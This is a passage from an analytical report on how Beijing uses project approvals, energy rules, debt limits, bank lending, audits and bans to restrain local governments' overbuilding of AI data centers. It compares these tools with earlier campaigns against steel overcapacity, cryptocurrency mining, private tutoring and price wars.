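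Many of the centers that opened in late 2025 were probably already under construction when Xi spoke, so this growth doesn't prove that local officials ignored him. Construction time is a weaker explanation for the growth in the summer of 2026, a year after his question.

Technology companies also had their own reasons to build. According to people cited by United Daily News, the AI developer Zhipu has finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips and has started operating part of it. Its rival Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers on July 19, 2026, because it needed its computing power for existing members. In August, United Daily News reported that Tencent planned another large increase in computing purchases that quarter. A local official who helps such companies build may be following Xi's advice to use local advantages.

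The kind of restraint Xi asked for would also barely change national totals. If 100 counties each canceled a 100 P center, they would remove 10,000 P, less than 3 percent of what China added between June and September 2026.

The location of new capacity is a better test. A 2026 survey by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that computing supply was still concentrating in leading provinces and national hubs, according to United Daily News. Beijing wants this, but companies might have chosen those places anyway for their power supplies and customers.

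The Economic Daily commentary does suggest disobedience, because it criticized copycat projects 14 months after Xi's question. It didn't say how many there were, so they could be a few cases or a common practice. A more convincing test would compare the number of small centers that local governments approved without signed customers after July 2025 with the number in the year before. If that number had hardly fallen, it would be much stronger evidence of disobedience than the growth in national capacity.

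## The central government's tools for restraining local projects

A warning from Xi Jinping stops a data center only if somebody then refuses the project a permit, electricity or money, or punishes the officials who approved it. Central agencies can do all of these things, but they designed most of their tools for other purposes, such as saving energy or reducing debt, and they rely on provinces and cities to apply them.

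### Project approval

Chinese planning agencies treat investment projects differently depending on who pays for them. A project that a government funds directly needs official approval, including a study of whether it is worth building. A company needs permission only for the types of project on a State Council list. It files its plans for other projects with the local development and reform commission, as most corporate data center projects have done. SeeTao's *New infrastructure* covers eleven that cleared filing in January 2026, including a 389 million yuan, 1,000 P center in Ningbo.

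The filing office checks that the project is legal but doesn't have to consider whether anyone will rent the chips. A local government financing vehicle is legally a company, so a city that builds through one can often use the filing process too.

Beijing has been trying to close this gap since at least 2025, when the NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centers. Thousands of centers backed by local governments had appeared in three years, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which retells a Reuters report. Reuters' sources also said that new centers had to meet conditions including an electricity contract and a minimum rate of use, and that local governments could no longer take part in small projects.

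Even counting the data centers is difficult. Table.Media's *Data centers* (2025) says China had licensed at least 7,000, while *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) counts only 449 at the end of 2023. The larger number presumably includes many small server rooms. An agency that wants to approve data centers one by one has to decide which of these to review.

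A year later, the consultancy Trivium China reported rumors of another attempt in *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (July 8, 2026). Regulators including the NDRC and MIIT had reportedly circulated guidance limiting the types of data centers that local governments may build. Neither agency appears to have published any such guidance, so it is unclear which types it covers, or whether it exists as described.

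The evidence that large projects need central approval is somewhat better. In September 2026, The Star reported BloombergNEF's finding that Beijing was forcing them to get national approval before construction, to limit speculative and duplicative investment. The article does not give the size threshold or identify the rule that imposes the requirement. Together, the reports suggest that the center now reviews the biggest projects and discourages local governments from building small ones. It is unclear what happens to medium-sized projects that companies pay for.

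Any size limit gives officials a reason to split projects. If the limit were 100 megawatts (MW), a city could present a 300 MW campus as four 75 MW projects with different owners. The city could also clear land and build roads before asking for approval, then argue that refusal would waste the money.

There is little evidence of enforcement. BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform* counts more than 100 canceled projects in the 18 months to mid-2025, but it attributes the cancellations to a lack of demand, so investors may have withdrawn without any order from Beijing. Dongguan announced its 100 billion yuan park in Shatian in the same month as the rumored guidance. Chen reports that towns and counties were then attracting new investment ahead of some major cities. Announcing the park breaks no rule if approval is required only before construction, and a park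 that size should need approval under almost any definition of "large." The NDRC's decision on whether to let it go ahead will be better evidence of how the requirement works in practice than the announcement is.

### Informal instructions

Chinese regulators often use "window guidance," in which they instruct officials or companies through meetings, phone calls or unpublished notices. The rumored July guidance would fit this pattern. Such instructions can take effect within days, and regulators can change them without admitting a mistake. Regulators can also target one kind of project while public policy continues to encourage the industry.

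NDRC guidance works best on organizations that depend on the agency for something else. A state bank or a national telecom company has good reason to obey an NDRC official who will decide on its next project. A county may receive only a softened version from its province, and an official there who has never seen the original text can truthfully say they don't know what the limit is.

Secrecy also makes it hard for anyone else to help with enforcement. A bank, journalist or rival city can point out that a project breaks a published rule, but can do little if the rule is known only through rumor.

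### Efficiency limits

Officials measure a data center's efficiency by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A center whose servers draw 100 MW and whose cooling and other systems draw 25 MW has a PUE of 1.25. China's average fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of a three-year plan that began in 2021, according to Ye. In 2024 the government set a goal of 1.25 for large centers by 2025.

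The Uptime Institute, a data center advisory body, says data centers in key regions must meet the PUE targets to get operating approval and licenses. New large centers should have a PUE below 1.3, or below 1.25 in the national hubs. CCTV News reported that MIIT's plan of September 7, 2026, tightens the limit for new large centers to below 1.2 by 2030. A developer that cannot show its design is efficient enough can therefore lose a project before construction. But provinces administer the targets and, according to the Uptime Institute, can set their own timelines and offer incentives.

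These limits have little to do with whether a center is useful. Suppose cooling and other systems use a fixed 8 MW plus a tenth of what the servers draw. When the servers draw 20 MW, the center uses 30 MW in total, for a PUE of 1.5. When they draw 80 MW, it uses 96 MW and the PUE falls to 1.2. An operator with few customers could therefore lower its PUE by running pointless calculations.

Under a 2026 notice from MIIT, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission ordered inspections of computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks (about 2 MW, at 2.5 kW per rack). The commission's list includes centers belonging to GDS, Baosight and other companies, including one of Tencent's. The threshold is low enough to cover many local centers, but the inspectors are looking for wasted electricity, so a well-cooled center could pass even if its chips were unwanted.

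Shanghai shows how a government can use energy quotas to choose between projects. In 2021, the same commission had experts compare proposals and then named the ones that would receive quotas. Five of those had exactly 3,000 racks and 18 MW each, which suggests that developers fitted their plans to the city's rules. Its January 2025 construction guidelines for intelligent computing centers call for developers to study feasibility and specify whom a center will serve. A city with scarce power and many applicants can be selective, but officials have less reason to turn projects away in places with spare wind power and few applicants.

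### The 80 percent renewable rule

The government has strengthened the wording of its 80 percent rule for new data centers in the national hubs from "strive for" to "ensure," according to Dagong Credit. Foreign coverage sometimes overstates the rule's scope. TechRadar's *China is shifting its new data centers to rural Eastern locations* applies it to all new data centers in the country, not just those in the hubs.

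The Zhongwei cluster in Ningxia shows what compliance involves. Its data center park got just over 65 percent of its electricity from renewables in 2025, Huanqiu reported. The park includes older centers, so that figure doesn't prove a violation. In May 2026, one China Mobile facility there began taking power directly from a 500-megawatt solar farm, and renewables now supply more than 80 percent of the facility's electricity, according to Xinhua's *China leverages green power to fuel computing boom* (2026). A 1.5-gigawatt wind farm is meant to provide power at night.

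Buying green certificates is much easier than building a wind farm. Each certificate represents 1,000 kWh of renewable electricity. A data center that draws 100 MW all year uses 876 million kWh, so it would need about 700,000 certificates to reach 80 percent renewable electricity. If they cost 5 yuan each, the bill would be 3.5 million yuan. Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy* gives a local electricity price of 0.33 yuan per kWh. At that price, the electricity itself would cost about 289 million yuan, so the certificates would add only about 1 percent, too little to deter anyone.

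Other energy plans are weaker than they sound in English. DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026) says the plan issued in July requires developers to plan new data centers together with renewable power, but the Chinese text, quoted by National Business Daily, uses *yindao*, "guide." A developer that ignored the guidance might lose favor but would not clearly be breaking a rule.

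### Grid connection and occupancy

Grid connection is potentially the strongest of the energy controls, especially where new connections are slow. Every data center needs electricity, and mayors can't give orders to the central state companies that run most of the grid.

But the central government is mostly trying to remove this obstacle. The National Energy Administration expects computing to need at least 100 billion kWh more each year from 2026 to 2030 and has urged grid companies to plan connections early, according to the Hong Kong newspaper am730. Electricity use by computing in the eight hubs has grown an average of 39.5 percent a year over the past three years, and in Inner Mongolia 66.5 percent. The energy rules may have influenced where companies built, but they didn't stop growth in the places Beijing favors.

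Direct connections to wind and solar farms further weaken the grid companies' control. The News' *China pilots direct renewable-power links for AI data centers* (2026) describes a June plan from the NDRC and the energy administration that encourages them. Global Times reports that one project in Inner Mongolia already sends more than 700 million kWh a year to a computing cluster over its own line, enough for an average load of 80 MW. Such projects still need approval, but the province may have more influence over that approval than over the public grid.

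Hubs also have to meet occupancy targets for their data centers. When the NDRC approved the hub clusters in 2022, it called for average rack occupancy of at least 65 percent. A cluster that falls short could in principle lose support for further building. But occupancy only requires equipment in the racks, so operators in a half-full cluster of 10,000 racks could reach the target by filling another 1,500 with cheap or obsolete servers. The target is also an average, so a popular data center can make up for an empty one in the same cluster.

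Under an NDRC plan described in the South China Morning Post's *Climate change*, local governments were not to give preferential land, funding or tax treatment to data centers outside the national clusters. The plan has not kept local money out of computing in those areas. Jiujiang offers computing subsidies and electricity rewards, although its province, Jiangxi, belongs to none of the eight hub regions. The city may have found a legal way to do this, for example by paying the customers instead of the data center.

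### Bond quotas and limits on financing vehicles

China's legislature approves a ceiling on local government debt each year, and the Ministry of Finance divides it among the provinces. The provinces issue bonds and share the proceeds with their cities and counties. In 2025 the provinces could issue 4.4 trillion yuan of new special bonds, which fund revenue-earning projects. A city without a quota cannot build with bond money, and if a province misuses its quota, the ministry can reduce it the next year.

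The quota limits how much a province borrows but has much less effect on what it builds. An AI center can qualify for bond funding if its sponsors forecast enough rental income, which gives them a strong incentive to forecast optimistically. In December 2024, the State Council relaxed the rules by letting ten provinces approve their own bond projects and allowing special bonds to supply the equity for computing facilities. If equity has to cover 20 percent of a project, 200 million yuan of bonds can support a center costing 1 billion yuan, with banks lending the rest.

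Limits on financing vehicles are meant to stop cities from borrowing outside the quota. Since 2021, regulators have barred banks from making working capital loans to vehicles that carry hidden government debt. Cities can respond by creating a new company with no hidden debt or by leasing the chips. A contractor can also borrow in the city's place to pay for construction, and the city reimburses it years later.

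Twelve heavily indebted regions face tighter limits. Reuters reported in January 2024 that the State Council had told them to delay or halt some state-funded infrastructure projects. Beijing was telling some of these regions to host more computing even as it told them to borrow less. The list included all four interior hubs (Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia) as well as Chongqing and Tianjin, though Inner Mongolia later said it had left the list.

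An indebted province can keep building data centers if someone else pays. Guizhou has kept adding them despite its debts, The Straits Times reports, and companies such as Huawei own many of them. The NDRC expects enterprises to provide most of the 4 trillion yuan for computing networks by 2030, according to Xinhua. Debt limits can stop a financing vehicle from buying chips in a poor county, where the worst waste tends to occur, but they have almost no effect on a technology company with its own cash.

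### Why swapping debt can restrain or free spending

Hidden local debt fell from 14.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2023 to 6.5 trillion at the end of 2025, according to official figures cited by The Korea Times. Much of the drop came from converting hidden debt into official bonds through the swap program, which the legislature approved in November 2024.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
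| Hidden debt, by official count | 14.3 trillion yuan | 6.5 trillion yuan | −7.8 trillion |
| Official local debt | 40.7 trillion yuan | 54.8 trillion yuan | +14.1 trillion |
| Total | 55.0 trillion yuan | 61.3 trillion yuan | +6.3 trillion |

The debt that Beijing acknowledges therefore grew, even as hidden debt fell by more than half.

Suppose a city's financing vehicle owes banks 10 billion yuan at 5 percent interest, due in three years. The province issues ten-year bonds at 2.5 percent, and the vehicle uses the money to repay the banks. Annual interest falls from 500 million yuan to 250 million, and the city has seven more years to repay the principal.

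The swap restrains the city because the city now owes the money openly. Interest payments appear in its budget, auditors can see the debt, and officials can no longer rely on the vehicle to refinance it quietly. If Beijing also prevents the vehicle from borrowing again, total debt will not rise above 10 billion yuan, and the city will eventually pay it down.

But the city can also spend 250 million yuan a year on other things, such as teachers' unpaid wages or compute vouchers, and the banks have 10 billion yuan to lend again. The financing vehicle no longer carries hidden debt, so it can present itself as an ordinary company and apply for a loan. In September 2025, Finance Minister Lan Fo'an said more than 60 percent of financing vehicles had left the official list after clearing their hidden debt. Some may have become real businesses, but others still have the same owner, managers and reasons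 to build what the mayor wants.

Whether the program restrains spending thus depends largely on how banks lend after the swap. If banks expect the city to rescue its company, they have little reason to examine a data center's customer list.

### Bank lending

Financial regulators can act faster than the budget process because a bank can stop lending the same week it is told to. Construction then stops when the developer runs out of cash. National regulators supervise even small banks, so they don't need local mayors' cooperation.

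However, banks can rarely tell a duplicate AI center from a sensible one, and regulators are asking them to lend more to technology companies. In May 2025, the central bank expanded a program of cheap funding for technology loans and equipment upgrades from 500 billion to 800 billion yuan. Loan officers can cite national policy when they approve an AI project and risk missing a lending target if they refuse it. City-owned banks face more pressure to lend because their shareholders may also own the data center.

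A blanket ban on lending to computing projects would be hard to misread, but it would also restrict credit to Alibaba's suppliers and the national telecom companies, which Beijing wants to build more.

### Fair competition law

The State Council's Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since August 1, 2024, restrict how cities use subsidies to compete with each other. Governments may not give particular companies tax breaks or selective subsidies unless a law, an administrative regulation or the State Council allows it. They also may not force outside companies to invest or set up a branch locally.

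Before a policy comes out, the department that drafted it normally conducts the review, and the market regulator at the same level of government joins in if a county or higher-level government will issue the policy. In a city, both bodies work under the mayor. Anyone can report a suspected violation to a higher market regulator, which can demand changes and recommend punishment for officials who refuse.

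Shenzhen's requirement that computing suppliers operate in the city looks vulnerable under the regulations. The city's vouchers are easier to defend because any local company that meets published conditions can apply. A secret promise of cheap land to one AI company is closer to what the regulations prohibit, but it may escape review if officials put it in a contract instead of a policy document.

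Cities can also invoke the regulations' exceptions for policies that promote scientific and technological progress or strengthen independent innovation. To qualify, a policy must have an end date or a condition for ending it, and there must be no alternative that would do less harm. A city can claim that almost any AI subsidy promotes technological progress. The market regulator could reject weak claims, but it would have to tell a city that its support for a national priority is illegal. The cases the regulator publicizes have tended to involve simpler offenses, such as bidding rules that favor local companies.

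### Audits and Party discipline

The National Audit Office checks public spending after the money is spent and reports its main findings to the legislature each June. In 2024 it criticized local governments for using irregular tax rebates to attract investment. Audit offices also review what leading officials did during their terms, including the debts they left behind. Local audit offices answer to both the local government and the audit office above them, so a city's auditors have to criticize the officials who control their budget.

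Auditors can establish that a computing center has no customers or that officials bought its chips without a proper tender. The auditors then demand corrections or pass evidence to the Party's disciplinary commissions, which can investigate any official who is a Party member. Central inspection teams can also visit a province and take complaints from the public.

Since January 2024, the Party's disciplinary rules have explicitly covered officials whose mistaken view of performance causes serious losses, and they punish wasteful image projects more heavily. Penalties range from a warning to expulsion. Officials remain liable for life for hidden debt. In August 2025, the Ministry of Finance publicized six cases of local officials punished for such debt, apparently to deter others.

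Unlike efficiency targets, discipline directly affects officials' careers, but investigations usually come long after the decision. Liuzhou's former Party secretary was punished eight years after work began on the city's railways, and most officials who approve a bad project can expect to have left their posts before anyone investigates. They can also say that the Party committee made the decision together and that national plans called for more computing.

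If inspectors punish every failed project as misconduct, cautious officials will stop backing good projects along with bad ones. Corruption is easier to punish without this effect, since honest officials have no reason to fear a bribery case, but a center can be useless even if nobody involved was corrupt. Changing how the Party assesses officials might deter useless projects earlier, if higher committees actually stopped rewarding such projects.

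### How quickly the foreign-chip ban took hold

In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that regulators had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while regulators would consider projects further along case by case. Reuters could not establish whether the order applied nationwide. The order, like the rumored guidance of July 2026, became public through sources rather than a published rule.

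According to the report, some projects stopped before construction began, including one in the northwest that had planned to use Nvidia chips. If so, the order had an effect within weeks.

It had several advantages over Xi's request not to follow trends. An inspector can identify a chip by looking at the server, and local officials can't justify an Nvidia chip by citing local conditions. The state could also withhold public money, which many data centers depend on. A city could comply and still open its center by buying chips from Huawei or another Chinese supplier. Some provinces made this cheaper by discounting electricity for centers with Chinese chips.

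It is hard to tell, however, whether data centers went without foreign chips because Beijing told them to or because they couldn't get them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in October 2025 that American export controls had already cut the company's share of China's advanced AI chip market from 95 percent to zero. Many data centers would have struggled to buy Nvidia's best chips whatever Beijing said. The fairest test of compliance would be how many foreign chips operators removed after installing them, but nobody has published that number.

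Operators also had ways around the restrictions. A city could argue that its project was more than 30 percent complete, or let a private company with no state funding own the servers. The draft plan for a national data center network that Constantin described would require at least 80 percent Chinese core technology, which leaves room for some foreign equipment, though "core technology" may cover more than AI chips. In its September plan, MIIT was still asking operators to do more to adapt their systems to Chinese chips.

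The ban is decent evidence that Beijing can, at short notice, change what local projects buy. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing could make the same cities give up their projects, because local officials would then lose the achievement they wanted to report.

### Which tools work best

The list below ranks the tools from most to least useful against wasteful local projects. The ranking is a judgment based on how the tools work, because too little has been published to compare their results.

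| Tool | Speed | Precision | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central project approval | Weeks or months | High | Moderate: cities can split or relabel projects |
| Grid connection and energy quotas | Months | Moderate | Difficult, except through private power lines |
| Informal instructions | Days or weeks | Depends on the wording | Easy for officials far from the agency |
| Limits on bank lending | Days or weeks | Low | Moderate: leasing and contractor credit |
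| Bond quotas and debt limits | About a year | Low | Moderate: new companies and optimistic forecasts |
| Audits and discipline | Years | High, but after the decision | Difficult once an investigation starts |
| Fair competition review | Months | Moderate | Easy: private contracts and the innovation exception |
| Efficiency, renewable and occupancy rules | Years | Low | Easy: certificates and unused servers |

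Central approval comes first because it is the only tool that lets officials ask who will use a particular data center before anyone builds it. It would work far better if the NDRC published the size limit, counted linked projects as one, and required signed customers. Reviewing every county's server room would still be impractical. Refusing those projects electricity or credit is simpler, and the financing vehicles behind the weakest ones would be hurt most by losing either.

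Informal instructions rank above debt limits because they work faster, but the order could change with the target. If a county is borrowing to buy unfamiliar chips, a strict ban on new loans to its financing vehicle would probably do more than a phone call, though a phone call might be enough to restrain a national telecom company.

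## Earlier campaigns to restrain local governments

Several times since 2004, Beijing has ordered local governments to give up projects or industries they wanted to keep. It eliminated illegal steel furnaces within about 18 months and closed most private tutoring companies even faster. But steel output kept rising, and cryptocurrency miners secretly returned after being banned. The mining ban is the closest parallel to restraining AI because it shut down power-hungry computing sites. The recent campaign against price wars in electric cars and solar panels is closer in one respect, because Beijing wants those industries to succeed even as it restrains them.

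### The steel plant that Beijing stopped in 2004

In early 2004, China's economy was growing at 9.8 percent a year, and the central government wanted to slow it. One of its targets was Jiangsu Tieben, a private company building a steel plant in the Jiangsu cities of Changzhou and Yangzhong. The company planned to spend 10.6 billion yuan and make 8.4 million tons a year, and it had illegally occupied 436 hectares of land, according to China Daily's *Illegal land use sinks iron project* (2004). Local officials had helped by splitting the project into 22 smaller ones that they could approve themselves.

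In April 2004, Premier Wen Jiabao chaired a meeting that decided to send a team from nine ministries to investigate the steelworks that Tieben was building in Changzhou. The police detained Tieben's founder, Dai Guofang, and construction stopped. Changzhou lost the largest investment it had attracted, but it could hardly have concealed the project because the investigators already knew the site.

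In June, China Daily (2004) reported that Beijing might also stop a $1.2 billion steelworks in Ningbo, which had allegedly started without central approval. The NDRC approved the project in 2006, after a state-owned steel company took a leading stake.

Stopping Tieben did little to restrain the industry. China made about 220 million tons of steel in 2003 and about 350 million in 2005. Even in Changzhou, a small steelmaker named Chen Bendong kept turning scrap into substandard steel after officials punished him in late 2004. Knowledge at Wharton reports that he later received a one-year prison sentence.

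### The steel cuts of 2016 and 2017

By 2016, China could make far more steel than it needed. The central government set out to close 100 to 150 million tons of annual capacity within three to five years, starting with 45 million tons in 2016. Local governments stood to lose tax revenue and, above all, jobs. In 2016, 700,000 steel and coal workers had to move to other work, according to SteelOrbis' *State Council* (2017). Beijing set aside 100 billion yuan to help resettle workers in the two industries, which made the closures easier for local governments to accept.

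At first, many localities closed mills that had already stopped working. According to Dialogue Earth, 28 steel-producing areas and central state-owned companies reported cutting 13 million tons of capacity in one month, about 30 percent of the annual target. S&P Global estimated that about 30 million of the more than 80 million tons removed in 2016 was already idle.

Greenpeace questioned whether the campaign had reduced capacity. Kevin Bai, an analyst at the consultancy CRU, recalculated the group's numbers and concluded that capacity had fallen by about 79 million tons. He accepted that companies had started with the easy targets, but said the government had also closed working mills.

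Closing steel capacity did not reduce output much, because the remaining mills could run for longer. They had a strong incentive to do so, since steel prices had risen 40 percent by October 2016 (Fortune 2016). Some closed mills also started up again.

Beijing responded by sending inspection teams to several provinces that November. In Jiangsu, the company Huada had illegally made up to 175,000 tons of low-quality steel, and inspectors found 63 more substandard producers, according to the State Council's *Two steel producers punished for violating capacity cut rules* (2016). The State Council held more than 100 officials accountable. They included the deputy governors of Hebei and Jiangsu, the two largest steel-producing provinces, according to Steel Technology's *Chinese officials punished for allowing steel restarts* (2016).

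Once provincial leaders saw how much Beijing cared about closing steel mills, they raised their own closure targets, according to S&P Global (2017). Local officials' habit of exceeding national targets, which now leads to too many data centers, helped close mills in 2016.

### How Beijing got rid of induction furnaces

The campaign was most successful against induction furnaces, which melt scrap with an electric current. Many small companies used them to make cheap, substandard steel. Earlier measures against them had failed, but this time the government set a deadline of June 30, 2017, and targeted the furnaces' supply of raw material.

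On January 13, 2017, the industry ministry banned scrap dealers from selling to induction furnace operators. Six days later, Beijing ordered provinces to search for illegal producers and send lists to central agencies. By February 8, a company in Jiangsu had sealed ten furnaces with a capacity of 2 million tons, according to a timeline from S&P Global (2017). CRU says some furnaces closed in early 2016 had restarted, but a second round of inspections caught them at the end of the year. The last furnaces were gone by June 2017.

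In all, the government closed about 140 million tons of induction furnace capacity, on top of the 115 million tons of other steel capacity it closed in 2016 and 2017. The legal mills benefited. Profits at medium and large steel companies rose sevenfold in 2017 to 177.3 billion yuan, according to Engineering News' *China aims to meet 2020 target for steel capacity cuts this year*. These companies had good reason to report any illegal competitor that reopened, though higher prices also tempted some closed mills to restart.

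China's official steel output rose from 808 million tons in 2016 to 1.065 billion in 2020. Part of this increase came from legal mills replacing induction furnaces, much of whose output had never been counted. Steelmakers could also build new capacity to replace what they closed. *Shell Game* (2024), by the American law firm Wiley Rein, argues that governments continued to support steel capacity through mergers, relocations and upgrades. The firm was arguing against Chinese subsidies, but the output figures support its broader point that the industry did not shrink.

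In 2021, Beijing told steelmakers to keep output below the previous year's level. Output fell to 1.03 billion tons, partly because of a slump in construction. Still, limiting output addressed the problem more directly than counting closed furnaces.

### The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining

Bitcoin miners use specialized computers to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. The network's total speed, known as the hashrate, is usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses. Many miners set up in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan for the cheap electricity. Some local governments there offered them tax breaks and cheap power, and some miners called their operations data centers.

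Inner Mongolia was the first to act against cryptocurrency mines. In March 2021, it announced that it would close all of them by the end of April to meet its energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). The State Council called for a national crackdown in May. Hong Kong Free Press (2021) reported that in June, Sichuan ordered 26 mines to close, told power companies to cut off their electricity within days, and instructed local governments to search for other mines.

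The NDRC and ten other central agencies then issued national rules in September. They banned new virtual currency mines and told local governments to phase out existing ones. Power companies could not supply new mines, and governments could not support them with public money. Superiors would also consider enforcement of the ban when judging local governments' energy saving, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). The NDRC asked local officials to look for unusual electricity use to find hidden mines. It also wanted them to call in miners' loans and end their tax breaks, Fortune (2021) reported.

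Local governments had relatively little to lose from the ban on cryptocurrency mining. Mines employed few people, and private owners had paid for most of the machines, which they could ship abroad. Regions with spare hydropower lost a buyer for it, but China had power shortages in 2021, and Huanqiu defended the ban as a way to save electricity for factories.

Enforcement extended to ordinary data centers. In 2022, Shanghai's economy and informatization commission told data center operators to check their own sites and sign a pledge not to mine cryptocurrency. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record. Courts also refused to enforce mining contracts, so a miner whose host stopped supplying electricity could not sue for lost income.

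### What happened to China's share of bitcoin mining

The best-known estimates come from the University of Cambridge. The later ones in the table are from Hashrate Index, which belongs to Luxor, a company that sells services to miners.

| Period | China's share | Hashrate in China | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% | About 70 EH/s (calculated) | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 EH/s | Cambridge |
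| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30.5 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | About 40 EH/s (calculated) | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% | About 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% | About 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

Before the national ban, China's share of Bitcoin mining had already fallen from about three-quarters to 46 percent. Mellor (2021), in *Is China's Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining's emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*, attributes that decline to the crackdown, but the 46 percent figure is for April, a month before the State Council acted.

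Some mining almost certainly continued in China after the crackdown, although Fortune (2021) reported in October that the crackdown had effectively eliminated it, based on a Cambridge estimate of zero. Cambridge relied on data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and split the reward. The pools recorded where their members' internet connections appeared to be, so a miner in Sichuan could appear to be in Germany by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another place.

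China's recorded hashrate jumped from zero to 30.5 EH/s in a single month, faster than anyone could have secretly built that many mines. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) suggests that many miners had kept working while hiding their location, then became confident enough to connect openly from China again. Others had moved to small, scattered sites or generated electricity off the grid.

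But the ban did shut down a great deal of mining. The worldwide hashrate, which does not depend on where miners claim to be, fell to a low of 57.5 EH/s on June 27, 2021, less than half its January level. The United States had 35.4 percent of the total by August, and the worldwide hashrate had almost fully recovered by December as miners set up abroad.

Cambridge has no recent estimate for China. The Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) surveyed mining companies instead of using data from pools, and companies breaking Chinese law had little reason to respond. CoinGeek notes that the survey obtained no data on China's share.

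Hashrate Index combines pool data with sales of mining machines and the software they use, as it explains in *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026). This should make VPNs less of a problem, but the result is still an estimate. If it is roughly right, China has more mining power now than before the ban, though its share of the world total is only about a quarter of what it was. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so Chinese miners do not necessarily use more electricity than they did in 2021.

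Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, ranks China third by hashrate, behind the United States and Russia. He attributes an 8 percent fall in China's hashrate over a year to enforcement in Xinjiang, but low bitcoin prices are another likely cause. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, hashrate fell about 4 percent in China and 8 percent in the United States, where mining is legal.

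Xinjiang also shows how local tolerance can return. According to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025), local authorities had tolerated remote mines whose owners kept quiet, until some began boasting about them on social media. In December 2025, a former mining executive claimed that inspections there had shut down at least 400,000 machines and removed about 100 EH/s of computing power from the network. The article found that much of the worldwide drop came from American miners who had switched off during a cold snap. The lasting loss in Xinjiang was probably in the low tens of EH/s.

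### Xiao Yi and the mine that posed as a data center

Xiao Yi was Party secretary of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi that shares its English name with the capital of Fujian, from 2015 to 2021. He wanted to develop the city's "digital economy" and worked with a businessman, Lin Qingxing (The Block, 2021). In 2017, Xiao led a delegation to Germany to help arrange a $1.69 billion deal between Fuzhou's high-tech zone, Lin's side and the German company Genesis Mining. The partners called the project a "supercomputer computing service center" (TechNode, 2021).

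The mining came to use a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity, according to Shen's *Crypto-mining Chinese official given life in prison for scheme involving bribes*. Prosecutors said Xiao gave the company money and cheap power, had it pose as a big data business, and told it to put on a show when inspectors visited. Coinlive reports that he also had officials falsify statistics that could have exposed the mining.

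The Party expelled Xiao in November 2021. In August 2023, a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison for offenses that included taking more than 125 million yuan in bribes and illegally helping the miners, according to Caixin Global's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023). The size of the bribes probably explains much of the sentence, so the case is a weaker warning to officials who build useless data centers without taking bribes.

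Xiao had courted the cryptocurrency mining company when Beijing's policy was less clear. In April 2019, the NDRC proposed adding mining to its list of industries to eliminate, but left it off the final version that November. It did not add mining until 2021, after which local officials could no longer claim that Beijing might approve.

### Private tutoring

On July 24, 2021, the Party leadership and the State Council ordered companies that tutored children in grades one to nine in school subjects to become nonprofits. They could no longer raise money on the stock market or teach on weekends, holidays or school vacations, and local governments could not approve new companies. The leadership wanted to reduce pressure on children and costs for their parents.

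Cities lost jobs and taxes when tutoring companies closed, but they did not usually own the companies or owe banks money for them. New Oriental, one of the largest, dismissed 60,000 people in 2021, according to its founder, Yu Minhong. Central education inspectors published progress reports twice a month and set up a website to expose violations. Parents and rival companies could report a tutoring center that stayed open.

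By February 2022, the number of physical tutoring companies covered by the rules had fallen from about 124,000 to 9,728, according to the Ministry of Education. The number of online companies fell from 263 to 34. The industry in its old form was gone within seven months, although some of the companies no longer counted had switched to other subjects.

Beijing had closed the companies, but parents still wanted tutors because their children had to pass the same competitive exams. Tutors began to teach in private apartments, and some wealthy families hired them as live-in household staff. The ministry introduced new penalties for illegal tutoring in 2023. New Oriental recovered by selling other courses and goods online, and its revenue for the year to May 2025 was $4.9 billion, compared with $4.3 billion in its last year before the rules.

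### Price wars in electric cars and solar panels

In July 2024, the Politburo warned against "involution-style" competition (*neijuan*), in which companies keep cutting prices and expanding until hardly anyone makes money. That December, the leadership promised to regulate the behavior of local governments as well as companies. Cities have invested in factories and carmakers, as Hefei did with NIO, so they have a lot to lose if those businesses close.

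Beijing tried to curb price cutting in the car industry without ordering companies to stop making cars. After BYD, the largest maker of electric cars, cut prices by up to 34 percent in May 2025, regulators criticized the price war, and 17 carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days. The industry's profit margin still fell from 4.3 percent in 2024 to 4.1 percent in 2025, according to the China Passenger Car Association. In February 2026, the market regulator issued guidelines against selling cars below cost.

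Checking compliance is harder than it was with steel furnaces. An inspector can see a discount but has to study a company's accounts to learn whether a price is below cost. Carmakers can also offer free features or cheap loans without changing the official price.

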